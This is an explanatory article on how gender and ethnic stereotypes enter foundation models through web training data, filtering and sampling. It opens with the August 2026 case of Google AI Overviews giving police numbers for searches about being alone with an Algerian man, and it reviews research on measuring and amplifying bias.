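# Gender and ethnic stereotypes in foundation models: how they arise, and developers' duties to remove them

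## Stereotypes, foundation models and the harm at issue

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad collections of text or images and that people use in many products, such as chatbots, search summaries, image generators and tools that rank job applications. The training material comes mostly from the web and contains stereotypes. A stereotype is a generalised belief that the members of a group share a trait, a role or a way of behaving, for example that women belong in nursing or that Algerian men are dangerous. Foundation models reproduce some of these stereotypes in their text, images and recommendations. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in current models and how well the remedies work, and lawmakers are still working out what duties developers have to the people affected.

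### The Google case of August 2026

On 23 August 2026 the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two Google searches on Instagram. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (Saliou, 2026), an article on the French technology site Next, transcribed them. Alicia first typed "je suis seule avec un italien" ("I am alone with an Italian"). An AI Overview, a short summary written by a Google language model, appeared above the ordinary results. It advised her to enjoy the Italian charm, and to listen to her intuition if she did not feel safe. She then repeated the search with "un algérien" ("an Algerian") in place of "un italien". By its second sentence, the new summary gave the numbers for the police (17) and for emergency text messages (114), in case she felt in danger or needed help.

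Dates in the coverage vary because a wave of complaints in French followed one in English. The video itself appears to have been posted on 23 August. Saliou and Hajdari (2026), in the Euronews report *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, both give that date, and Adil (2026), in *« Je suis seule avec un Algérien »*, wrote on 26 August that it had been posted three days earlier. The English-language complaints had started by 20 August, when Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, confirmed a Reddit user's discovery that the search "I'm alone with an African" brought up advice to lock the door and call the emergency services.

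The Moroccan example, often shared with the video, comes from a test that the regional newspaper *Charente Libre* ran on AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search. *Avec un Marocain, Google conseille la police* (Sébastien A., 2026) relayed the results. For a Moroccan, the answer mentioned an "uncomfortable situation", included a question about whether the user felt threatened, and listed the emergency numbers 17 and 114 and the French helpline for women who suffer violence. For a Spaniard, it gave a Spanish phrase for proposing a coffee or a beer. For a Nigerian, it recommended a public place or a room with a lock and warned against sharing bank details, although the user had not mentioned money. For a Corsican, it suggested that she might mean a Cursinu, a breed of dog.

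The typed sentence contains no question, threat or request, so the model has to infer what the user wants from little more than the nationality and the genders marked by French grammar: "seule" shows that the speaker is a woman, and "un Algérien" that the other person is a man. Gender and ethnic stereotypes combine in most of these answers, which assume a scene between a woman and a man and treat it as a date or an emergency depending on the man's origin.

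Next then tried the experiment on three chatbots: Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Saliou reports that all three favoured the Western nationalities in the test and disfavoured several African ones, to differing degrees. All three also presented "gitans", a French term for Roma people, as dangerous from the outset. Saliou attributes this to how common anti-Roma racism is, which is plausible, though a test of outputs cannot establish it. The comparison between the chatbots is also inexact because, according to Hajdari, only Gemini responded directly to the bare statement. Next had to rephrase it as a question before ChatGPT and Claude gave comparable answers. A chatbot that gives such an answer only when asked a direct question is somewhat better than one that offers a police number without being asked.

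Google responded publicly on 20 August, before the French video. It wrote on X that the results for this type of search were "not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements, Hajdari reports. It has also said that the answers vary with the exact search and are not limited to one group. By 26 August, when HuffPost tried the prompts that had earlier produced warnings, it got generic replies or requests for more context.

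The fix did not reach every language at once. *L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali* (Capoccia, 2026), an article for the Italian fact-checking site Facta, describes a test of about 45 nationalities that the site ran in Italian on 26 and 27 August. For a woman alone with a Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian or Albanian man, Google's AI gave the same warning each time, with the general emergency number and a helpline for violence and stalking. If the man was German or Norwegian, it advised her to be open. When Facta reversed the sexes, the warning disappeared for every nationality except Albanian.

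*Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Google told Futurism, the site that published Tangermann and Christian's article, that the word "alone" had tripped a safety flag. This explanation fits some of the evidence but is incomplete. Drecksler notes that a search about someone from Virginia Beach still returned the warning after the nationality searches had begun returning neutral results, and Capoccia found that "white person" and "Christian" triggered an alarm in Italian while "black person" and "Muslim" did not. However, the Italian and Algerian searches both contained "alone", and only the Algerian one produced police numbers.

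The religious results also reversed between tests. The search researcher Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, had reproduced a hostile answer for "muslim" in English a few days earlier and found nothing similar for "christian" or "hindu". Mitra suggests that users see different answers because search results depend on the place, the time and the user, and because Google may be sampling among several possible answers instead of always showing the most likely one. The press tests therefore establish that these answers appeared to many people and in at least three languages, but not how often. Measuring that would require running each search many times under fixed conditions.

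### How a model comes to give such an answer

Gemini is the name of both a chatbot and the family of foundation models behind it. Google builds these models in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict what comes next, adjusting its internal numbers slightly after each error. Nobody tells the model what Algerians are like, but if French web pages often mention Algerians in crime reports and Italians in travel writing, it learns that words about danger are more likely to follow a mention of Algerians, and words about charm a mention of Italians. The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues text but does not yet respond reliably to users.

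Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on example answers, human ratings or automatic rewards, which shape its tone, refusals and caution. This training can teach the model to offer a helpline to a frightened user, which is helpful in most conversations. In the August answers, a learned link between "Algerian" and danger may have triggered a learned habit of giving emergency numbers. The web pages from which an AI Overview draws could also have contributed, as could a separate safety filter of the sort Google's explanation implies. An outsider typing searches cannot tell these causes apart, which is one reason it is hard to decide who should fix what.

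Google is the developer of Gemini, the organisation that trains the model. It is also the provider, the term in EU law for whoever places a model or system on the market under its own name. The developer and the provider are often different companies. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on top of Gemini and sells it under its own brand, the firm is the provider of the tool, while Google remains the developer of the model. A supermarket chain that screens applicants with the tool is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The supermarket sees the applicants but has to rely on Google, which never sees them, to retrain the model.

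### Bias, harm and discrimination

The answer about the Italian is also a stereotype, though a flattering one, because it assigns him a seductive character based only on his nationality. A generalisation can still be a stereotype even if a statistic supports it. Most nurses are women, but that does not establish the gender of a particular nurse in a story, a picture or a job application.

"Bias" is a less precise word, and people who argue about biased AI often mean different things by it. One meaning is statistical skew, a systematic gap between a set of outputs and the reference they ought to match. If men hold 80 of every 100 engineering jobs and an image generator draws 95 of every 100 engineers as men, the skew is 15 percentage points. Another meaning is unequal treatment, where two requests that are alike in every relevant respect get different results. Alicia's two searches are a clear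 example, since she changed only the nationality. Bias can also mean demeaning portrayal, as when a chatbot presents Roma people as dangerous. That demeans them regardless of how the chatbot portrays other groups.

A system can be biased in one of these senses but not in another. An image generator could match the labour market exactly, and so have no skew, yet still draw nearly every nurse as a woman. A chatbot that insulted all nationalities in the same terms would treat them equally. Reducing one kind of bias can also create another. A developer who makes the generator draw half of all engineers as women weakens a stereotype but, in the example above, moves the output 30 percentage points away from the labour market. Whether that is an error depends on what the picture is for. A textbook publisher who wants girls to consider engineering may prefer the even split, but a historian illustrating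 a 1950s design office would not.

Stereotypes in foundation models matter because of the harm they cause. Representational harm comes from the way a group is portrayed, including from its absence. An Algerian man in Lyon suffers it when he reads that a woman alone with him might need the police, even though he loses no money or opportunity. Allocative harm occurs when a group gets fewer jobs, loans or services, as when a recruitment tool ranks applications with Algerian names below equally good ones with French names and the applicants miss out on interviews. Representational harm can lead to allocative harm. For example, a landlady who has read enough warnings about Algerian men may turn one down and let the room to someone else.

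Discrimination law instead classifies harm by how the disadvantage came about. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, as when a letting agency's chatbot turns an applicant away for being Roma. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. For example, a screening tool that marks down every gap in a CV applies the same rule to everyone, but women lose more interviews because they take long parental leave more often than men. This division is somewhat harder to apply to foundation models, because a model can infer a person's likely sex or origin from a first name or a turn of phrase and act on that guess without anyone having entered the information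 or written a rule.

### One model, many companies

A single prejudiced recruiter does limited damage as long as there are other employers, but shared models weaken that protection. If recruiters at ten employers each have an independent three in ten chance of unfairly rejecting a certain qualified woman, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If all ten employers instead use the same model, which has a three in ten chance of making that mistake and repeats it for every employer, the chance that all ten reject her is three in ten. Real cases fall somewhere between these figures, because companies add their own instructions and data to a model and its answers vary from one run to the next. But one employer's error is still less likely to be offset by another's fair decision than it would be among independent recruiters.

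Switching to another supplier may not help much either. Next found the same broad pattern in models from three rival companies. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) connects the Google affair with StereoTales, a study by the AI security firm Giskard, in which all 23 models tested, across ten languages, reproduced harmful associations. Developers who collect their text from the same web can arrive at similar stereotypes without copying one another. Concentration does have an advantage, since one developer's correction can reach every company and user downstream. But Facta's results in Italian, a week after Google had promised improvements, suggest that such corrections can be patchy.

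### Where the research began

Research on stereotypes in language technology took off with word vectors, which are lists of numbers representing words. A program computes them from large amounts of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined vectors computed from Google News articles. Arithmetic on such vectors can solve analogies, including the one in the paper's title. The researchers used the vectors to generate 150 analogies between "he" and "she", and at least five of ten crowd workers saw a gender stereotype in 29 of them. As a remedy, the paper proposed subtracting a "gender direction" from the vectors. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used vectors computed from a vast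 crawl of the web and devised a formula to measure how closely two sets of words are associated. They found associations that psychologists had already measured in people. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, and women's names were more closely associated with family and men's names with careers. The vectors also reflected the actual share of women in 50 occupations, with a correlation of about 0.9, so the same procedure had captured both fact and prejudice without distinguishing between them.

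## How stereotypes get into training data

To build a training set, a developer downloads web pages with a program called a crawler, filters out most of them, and removes duplicates. For an image model, the developer also pairs each picture with the text that accompanied it online. Stereotypes enter the data in several ways. Some groups write less of the web than others, so a model learns about them mostly from outsiders. The text links certain groups to certain jobs or crimes. Writers tend to mention what strikes them as unusual about a person and leave out what they take for granted. Filters meant to remove offensive or badly written pages also delete a disproportionate amount of writing by and about minorities.

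### Who writes the web

Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a new snapshot of the web roughly every month. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, an English dataset that Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot and used to train T5, an early language model. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses, servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03%, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many websites rent servers abroad, so these figures overstate the gap by an unknown amount.

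Developers usually add text they consider good, such as Wikipedia, books and news. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviewed who writes these sources. Women remain underrepresented among Wikipedia's editors despite attempts to correct this. In 2018, members of racial minorities made up 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff. OpenAI chose the training pages for its 2019 model GPT-2 by collecting links that users had upvoted on Reddit, a discussion site whose users were 71% male in 2016. In an open copy of that dataset, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest contributors were mostly British and American news outlets.

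A group that writes little can still appear often in training data, because others write about it. If few Roma people publish in French, for example, a model trained on French pages will learn about them mainly from news reports and other people's comments.

### What the text links together

Dodge and colleagues looked for such associations in C4 by counting positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention an ethnic group. These words were positive 73.2% of the time near "Jewish" and 65.7% of the time near "Arab". The gap was 7.5 percentage points across C4 and 4.5 points in its *New York Times* articles, and there was no gap in its Al Jazeera articles.

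A question-answering model built on T5 showed the same pattern. When the researchers asked it questions such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver, it tended to choose "Arab" for the unflattering answers. Dodge and colleagues point out that this match does not prove the text caused the model's bias. The word counts are also not proof that the writers were prejudiced. Journalists use many negative words when they report on a war, even if they feel no hostility towards the people living through it, but a model that learns from word patterns may still associate those people with the negative words.

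The text that developers add in post-training also contains gender associations. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) audited the 2.1 million pairs of instructions and answers used to post-train OLMo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data. Female words were 7.7% more common than male ones, yet most of the 15 occupations they checked appeared more often with men. Part of this skew reflects the labour market, since men hold most of the jobs in many of these occupations.

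### Filters and duplicates

Filtering largely determines what text a model is trained on. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI filtered and deduplicated 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text, keeping 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%.

C4's developers deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting obscenities. This blocklist removed about 30 million pages and a fifth of the remaining text. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

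Researchers used a statistical model that recognises dialects of English from word choice to estimate whose writing the blocklist removed. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages that the model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so it may recognise these dialects poorly in web pages, and a dialect does not establish an author's ethnicity.

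The blocklist also leaves most of the shortage of African American English in C4 unexplained. The dialect made up just 0.07% of the finished dataset, and the removal rates imply that restoring every blocked page would raise its share to only about 0.11%. People may post little of the dialect on ordinary web pages, C4's other filters may have discarded it, or the dialect model may have failed to detect it.

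OpenAI instead filtered the text for GPT-3 by training a program called a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, and using its score as a measure of quality. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on articles from US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. The individual effects were modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a score one percentage point higher, and all the measured factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. The main analysis left out ethnicity, so it supports claims about class and place more than claims about minorities.

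Gururangan and colleagues show that "quality" meant resemblance to a few favoured sources. Reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores, and Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction. Students' opinion pieces that used "I" or "you" scored about five points lower than similar pieces without these words. They argue that no single standard of quality suits every use of a language model, and that developers should at least document the one they choose.

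Recent audits show that filters still treat groups differently. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared published filters and found that those based on word lists or harmful-text classifiers always removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Quality filters at first seemed to affect men more. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on English sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. One filter, a list of sexual words of the kind used for C4, flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. It flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people.

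These rates are far higher than the share of text a developer would lose, because the sample contained only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The sexual word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, while a classifier trained on abusive Reddit posts flagged 0.4%, which suggests that the choice of filter matters more than any general hostility in the text. Two linguistics students then reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. However, two reviewers are too few to settle what counts as harmful, and Stranisci and colleagues had picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

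Duplicates also distort the data. If 200 websites republish one agency story about a crime by a Moroccan man, a model trained on all the copies receives the same association 200 times. Removing duplicates reduces this effect, but a program that looks for identical text will miss versions that editors have rewritten. Many duplicates may also remain if the developer filters loosely. Nearly 30% of the image-text pairs in one widely used dataset, about 700 million, were duplicates.

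### Pictures and their captions

LAION is a family of public datasets of pictures and captions that developers have used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The captions are mostly alt-text, the short description that a web author attaches to a picture for blind readers and search engines. LAION's makers took pictures and alt-text from Common Crawl and kept the pairs that a model called CLIP scored as good matches. CLIP also learned from pictures and captions on the web, so its scores may reflect stereotypes too.

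Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) found pornography and demeaning stereotypes in LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million image-text pairs. LAION then released much larger datasets. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hateful language was less common in one of these, LAION-2B-en, which holds about two billion English pairs. A program that detects racist and misogynist language classed 0.298% of 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M as probably hateful, targeted or aggressive, compared with 0.344% of 12.8 million captions from LAION-2B-en. This is an increase of about 15%, or 12% with the most cautious allowance for sampling error.

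The shares are small, but 0.344% of two billion is around seven million captions, and Birhane and colleagues put the number closer to eight million for the full set. Some of the program's judgements are also debatable, such as the hate score of 0.90 out of 1 it gave a hostile headline about President Biden's spending and illegal immigrants. The comparison still holds if such misreadings are equally common in both datasets. The cause of the increase is less certain, because LAION had relaxed the required match between picture and caption from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger set. This looser filtering may explain the rise better than the dataset's size.

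LAION provides a filter for explicit images, but it does not check captions. After Birhane and colleagues applied it to the larger dataset, they still classified 0.24% of the remaining captions as probably hateful. Some of these captions described sexual violence against women, although the photographs they accompanied were inoffensive.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label nearly 200 million people pictured in the dataset by apparent gender and ethnicity. About 42% looked like men and 35% like women. About 28% looked White, roughly four times as many as looked Black, the next largest group. In more than half of the cases, the software had too little information to assign an ethnicity.

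The researchers then selected pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. They compared each group's share of these pictures with its share of the whole dataset:

| Apparent group | Difference from the expected share of crime-related captions |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
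| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People who looked Middle Eastern therefore appeared about three times as often as expected. The software guessed ethnicity from appearance, though it agreed with human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other. It learned each ethnic category from pictures whose captions named related countries or peoples. If many of the Middle Eastern examples were news photographs, the software may recognise Middle Eastern people more readily in settings where crime words are common, which would inflate the 206% figure.

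Caption writers also leave out details they expect readers to assume. Someone who uploads a photograph of a surgeon may write just "surgeon" if he is a White man, but "female surgeon" or "Black surgeon" otherwise. A model trained on such captions learns to associate the plain word with White men more strongly than the profession's makeup justifies. The direct evidence for this in LAION is thin. Girrbach and colleagues found that the topics most typical of White people included ageing, pregnancy and flowers, whereas those for Middle Eastern men included weapons and the military. They take this as a sign that White people are the default in the dataset. However, software wrote the descriptions they analysed, so the finding reflects the kinds of pictures people put online, not what they left out of their captions.

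### Women's ages online

Most stereotypes are hard to compare with reality because there is no agreed way to measure the trait. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, *Nature*, October 2025) focuses on age because records exist for it. The study covers nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources including Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube.

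For the main Google dataset, researchers searched for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and 6,392 paid raters judged the gender and age group of the faces. On a seven-step age scale, women were rated 0.37 steps younger than men in ordinary searches. They were also rated younger in searches that specified gender, such as "female doctor" and "male doctor". Photographs of celebrities with known birth dates showed the same gap without relying on raters' estimates. Women in these photographs were on average 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. In one collection of YouTube clips, 33% of the women and 20% of the men were classified as young.

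The celebrity figures partly reflect whom the film industry hires, so the comparison with ordinary workers is more informative. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. The researchers matched 867 of their categories to census occupations, but age figures by gender were available only for five broad industries, so the comparison is coarse. In sales, management, and natural resources and construction, Google's pictures showed a wider age gap than the census did in any year. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year, yet the pictures showed men as older. The gap tended to be wider for prestigious and well-paid occupations, but the correlations were weak, around 0.1.

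The association between men and old age also appears in text. The more closely GPT-2 Large associated a social category with men, the more closely it associated that category with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed similar patterns.

Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether the pictures influence people, in an experiment with 459 Americans. One group searched Google for pictures of occupations and then estimated the average age of the people who do those jobs. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples, and then made the same estimates. Participants who had picked an image of a woman guessed 1.75 years younger than the control group, and those who had picked an image of a man guessed 0.64 years older. Participants chose the pictures themselves, so some of this difference may come from beliefs they already held. The researchers therefore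 also compared them with control participants who already thought of an occupation as mostly female or mostly male. The age gap was still about 0.8 years wider among those who had seen pictures.

In the last part of the study, in June 2024, the researchers had GPT-4o mini, one of the models behind ChatGPT, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under 16 female and 16 male names. The names included Allison Baker and Matthew Owens, according to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*. On average, the model made the women 1.6 years younger than the men, had them graduate 1.3 years later and gave them almost a year less experience. When the model invented the applicant's name and gender, the men were again older, by 1.3 years.

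The model then scored all the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women, so older men scored highest. Among young applicants, however, women scored higher than men. Science News omits this when it writes that the chatbot ranked women as less qualified. The extra benefit of age for men was 0.04 points per year, or about 1.6 points between the ages of 25 and 65. This difference is small, but it could decide the order of a shortlist on which most scores are nearly equal. The model was also scoring résumés it had written itself, which gave men more experience, so the test cannot fully separate biased scoring from biased writing.

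Stanford University (2025) reports that the researchers criticise companies for relying too heavily on simple filters. Such filters miss the age gap, for example, because a single picture of a young woman at a desk contains nothing offensive. The stereotype becomes visible only across thousands of pictures.

### What closed datasets leave unknown

C4 and LAION are open to inspection, but the developers of the leading chatbots do not publish their training data. Birhane and colleagues complained in 2023 that Google had withheld essential details about the training data in the papers introducing its image generators Imagen and Parti. *What Are They Filtering Out?* found that most developers also keep the implementation of their filters closed, so outsiders cannot rerun them to see which groups they remove. EU law now requires a public summary of the training content, but researchers cannot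 count associations from a summary.

In the case of the Google searches of August 2026, outsiders therefore cannot find out how often Gemini's French training text mentions Algerians, how much of that text is crime reporting, which pages Google filtered out, or whether Google added other material to offset the pattern. The audits of C4 and LAION do not provide this information, because they cover older and mostly English material.

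C4, LAION and Google's image results are different selections from the web, and all of them contain stereotyped associations, so a developer who trains on a broad crawl almost certainly starts with some. Where both the data and the model are open, these associations also predict much of the model's behaviour. Girrbach and colleagues counted how often pictures captioned with a given word, such as "sailor", showed women or men. These counts alone predicted 60–70% of the variation in gender bias between words in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The same test for ethnicity was inconclusive because the dataset had too few pictures of non-white people for many of the words. It is therefore safer to infer from public data that a closed model has absorbed gender stereotypes than to estimate how strongly it links a particular ethnic group with crime.

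## How training turns patterns in the data into stereotyped answers

In pretraining, a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by giving a probability to every token that could follow. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the error is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.30 if it was 0.1.

### Why a model reproduces frequencies

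Suppose that after a sentence about a nurse, the next word in the training text is "she" 70% of the time and "he" 30% of the time. If the model gives "she" a probability of q and "he" the rest, its average error is

−0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q).

This comes to 0.69 if q is 0.5 and 0.76 if q is 0.9. The lowest possible value is 0.61, at q = 0.7. A model that gives "she" too high a probability has a large error every time "he" turns up, so training pushes it towards the frequency in the data. The formula works the same way whether the pattern is a rule of grammar, a fact about the labour market or a slur.

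Models also seem to pick up stereotypes while they are learning basic language skills. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. The tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "lazy" or "diligent" in a sentence about Italians. The score is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version. In OLMo 2 1B, a small model, this score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also acquiring basic language ability, and then changed little.

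Yahia and colleagues also counted how often the paired words occurred together in the training text. These counts did not correlate with the model's preferences at the start of training, but by step 2,000 they correlated positively. We would expect this if a model learns to associate Italians with laziness much as it learns to associate bread with butter. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

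### From a probability to an answer

A trained model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software needs a rule for choosing one. Suppose the data refer to nurses as "she" 70% of the time, and the model learns that proportion. If the software always chooses the most likely word, it will call every nurse "she", whereas choosing at random according to the probabilities keeps the share at 70%.

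Most systems use something in between, which developers control with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2. Squaring 0.7 gives 0.49 and squaring 0.3 gives 0.09, so the new probability of "she" is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

| Rule for choosing the word | Share of nurses who become "she" |
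|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 70% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 77% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 99% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% |

Lowering the temperature can strengthen a stereotype even when the model has learned the correct frequency from the data. Developers have a good reason to lower it, since this makes odd and incoherent answers rarer, but it also makes every minority rarer. A job in which 30% of the workers in the data are women would have only 16% women in the output at a temperature of 0.5.

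Temperature has a less consistent effect in experiments. For *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) generated more than three million texts about 220 occupations with an earlier model, OLMo 7B, and two post-trained versions of it. They varied the prompts and the sampling rule, including temperatures of 1 and 0.7, and these choices explained less than 3% of the variation in the share of women. Part of the effect may have cancelled out, because a lower temperature should add women to mostly female jobs and remove them from mostly male ones. Temperature mattered more in the experiment by Gadhia and colleagues, who had OLMo 3 write stories about workers without specifying their gender. Each rise of about 0.3 in temperature cut the odds of a female character by 29%. This would be expected if the stories already leaned towards women, since a higher temperature weakens any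 existing lean.

### Measuring amplification

Amplification means that an association is stronger in a model's outputs than in its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, gave it a formal definition, using models that label what people are doing in photographs. For an activity o and a gender g, they define a bias score:

b(o, g) = number of pictures of o with g / number of pictures of o with any gender.

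The amplification for an activity is the score computed from the model's labels for new photographs minus the score computed from the training labels. The mean amplification is the sum of these differences for every pair of activity and gender in which the gender has more than an equal share of that activity's training pictures, divided by the number of activities.

Women were the cooks in 66% of the training pictures of cooking and in 84% of the model's labels, an amplification of 18 percentage points. The mean amplification over 212 activities was 5 points, and 7.2 points for activities in which one gender already accounted for more than 70%. However, fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. By the same measure, the amplification in the nurse example is 14 points at a temperature of 0.5 and 30 points when the software always picks the most likely word.

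A labelling model can exaggerate patterns in its training data. Zhao and colleagues point out that a program trained only to be right as often as possible can learn to choose the majority label every time. If two thirds of cooks are women, "woman" is the better guess for every cook whose face is blurred, even though a third of those guesses will be wrong.

Their definition assumes that the new pictures resemble the training pictures. That is reasonable when both come from one collection, but an image generator works from prompts that people write, and these may look quite unlike the captions it learned from. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that this difference accounts for most of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion. They generated 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A photo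 of the face of an engineer". They then compared the share of women with the share in LAION, the model's training data, selecting the training pictures in several ways:

| Comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Mean amplification, percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without words that reveal gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
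| Similar captions without words that reveal gender | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

Caption writers cause much of the gap between the training pictures and the generated ones by mentioning gender when it strikes them as unusual. Captions in LAION specified gender for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Women appeared in 25% of all the training pictures of engineers, but in only 10% of those whose captions did not specify gender. When the prompt did not specify gender either, the generator also drew women 10% of the time.

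The last figure in the table somewhat understates amplification, because many training captions specify the person's gender and the generator only has to follow them. With captions that do not specify gender, amplification was 2.05 points. With a portrait prompt, it was still 8.72 points after the researchers matched the captions as closely as they could, and they could not explain the remainder.

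Whether the model exaggerated the imbalance or learned the captions faithfully makes no difference to someone who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten, but it matters to a developer, who might rewrite the captions instead of changing the model. The result is also a reason to be cautious about similar claims for text. Thaler and colleagues report that occupations were on average 25 points away from an even gender split in OLMo 7B's pretraining data and 35 points away in the base model's output. But they counted gendered words sentence by sentence in the data, whereas in the output they discarded every text that mentioned both genders. Some of the ten-point rise may come from this difference in method.

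### When an object in the scene suggests a gender

A model predicts from everything in the prompt, so irrelevant details can affect its answer. Researchers call this semantic leakage. For example, if a prompt mentions that a man likes yellow, a model may predict that he drives a school bus. This could be a poor inference about what sort of person he is. In October 2026, *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen) tested this explanation by attaching the detail to someone else.

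Researchers gave nine models prompts saying that Henry likes koalas and asking for Michael's favourite food, and measured whether the answers were closer in meaning to "koalas" than answers to a prompt that mentioned only Michael. If the detail about koalas did not leak into the answers, this should happen about half the time. It happened more often in all nine models, and four of them leaked more when the detail was about someone else than when it was about the person the question asked about. A mistaken profile of Michael cannot explain this, because the prompt gives no information about him.

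The researchers then tested gender stereotypes using 124 things that people associate with women or men, such as a cosmetics store and a hardware store. Each prompt had a direct version, in which someone shopped at the store, and an indirect version, in which someone only walked past it. The model had to give the person's likely gender. Each version had its own control, in which someone shopped at "some store" or walked down the street. Chen and colleagues used four wordings and two question formats, and collected ten answers to each prompt.

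When a female-associated thing was merely present, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% in the control to 34.8%. Across all 124 things, mere presence shifted answers towards the stereotype 73% as much as direct contact did. Immediately after the first sentence, before any question, direct contact multiplied the odds of the stereotyped pronoun ("she" or "he") by about 2.2 on average, and mere presence multiplied them by about 1.9.

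The controls are good but not perfect. Gender-neutral things such as a coffee shop also moved the models slightly towards "she", although this cancels out in the average over female and male things. Some of the indirect sentences may contain a little real information about the person's gender. In one, someone sees an online advertisement for the store, and advertisers often choose their audience by gender. The prompts were in English and short, so the effect could be weaker in a long document with many competing details.

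The nine models were four base models, their post-trained versions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Leakage occurred in all of them, so post-training does not remove it. Whether post-training reduces the gender effect is less clear. The main gender figures combine all nine models, and the pronoun test covers only the base models, because post-trained ones give "she" and "he" almost no probability at that point in the text. Chen and colleagues chart each model's answers separately but draw no conclusion about the difference between base and post-trained models.

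### What post-training changes

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer continues the prediction training on a much smaller set of example requests and good answers. The model's predictions move towards the frequencies in those examples. Next, raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores answers. The chatbot then writes many answers, and a program adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more probable. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the chatbot from the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

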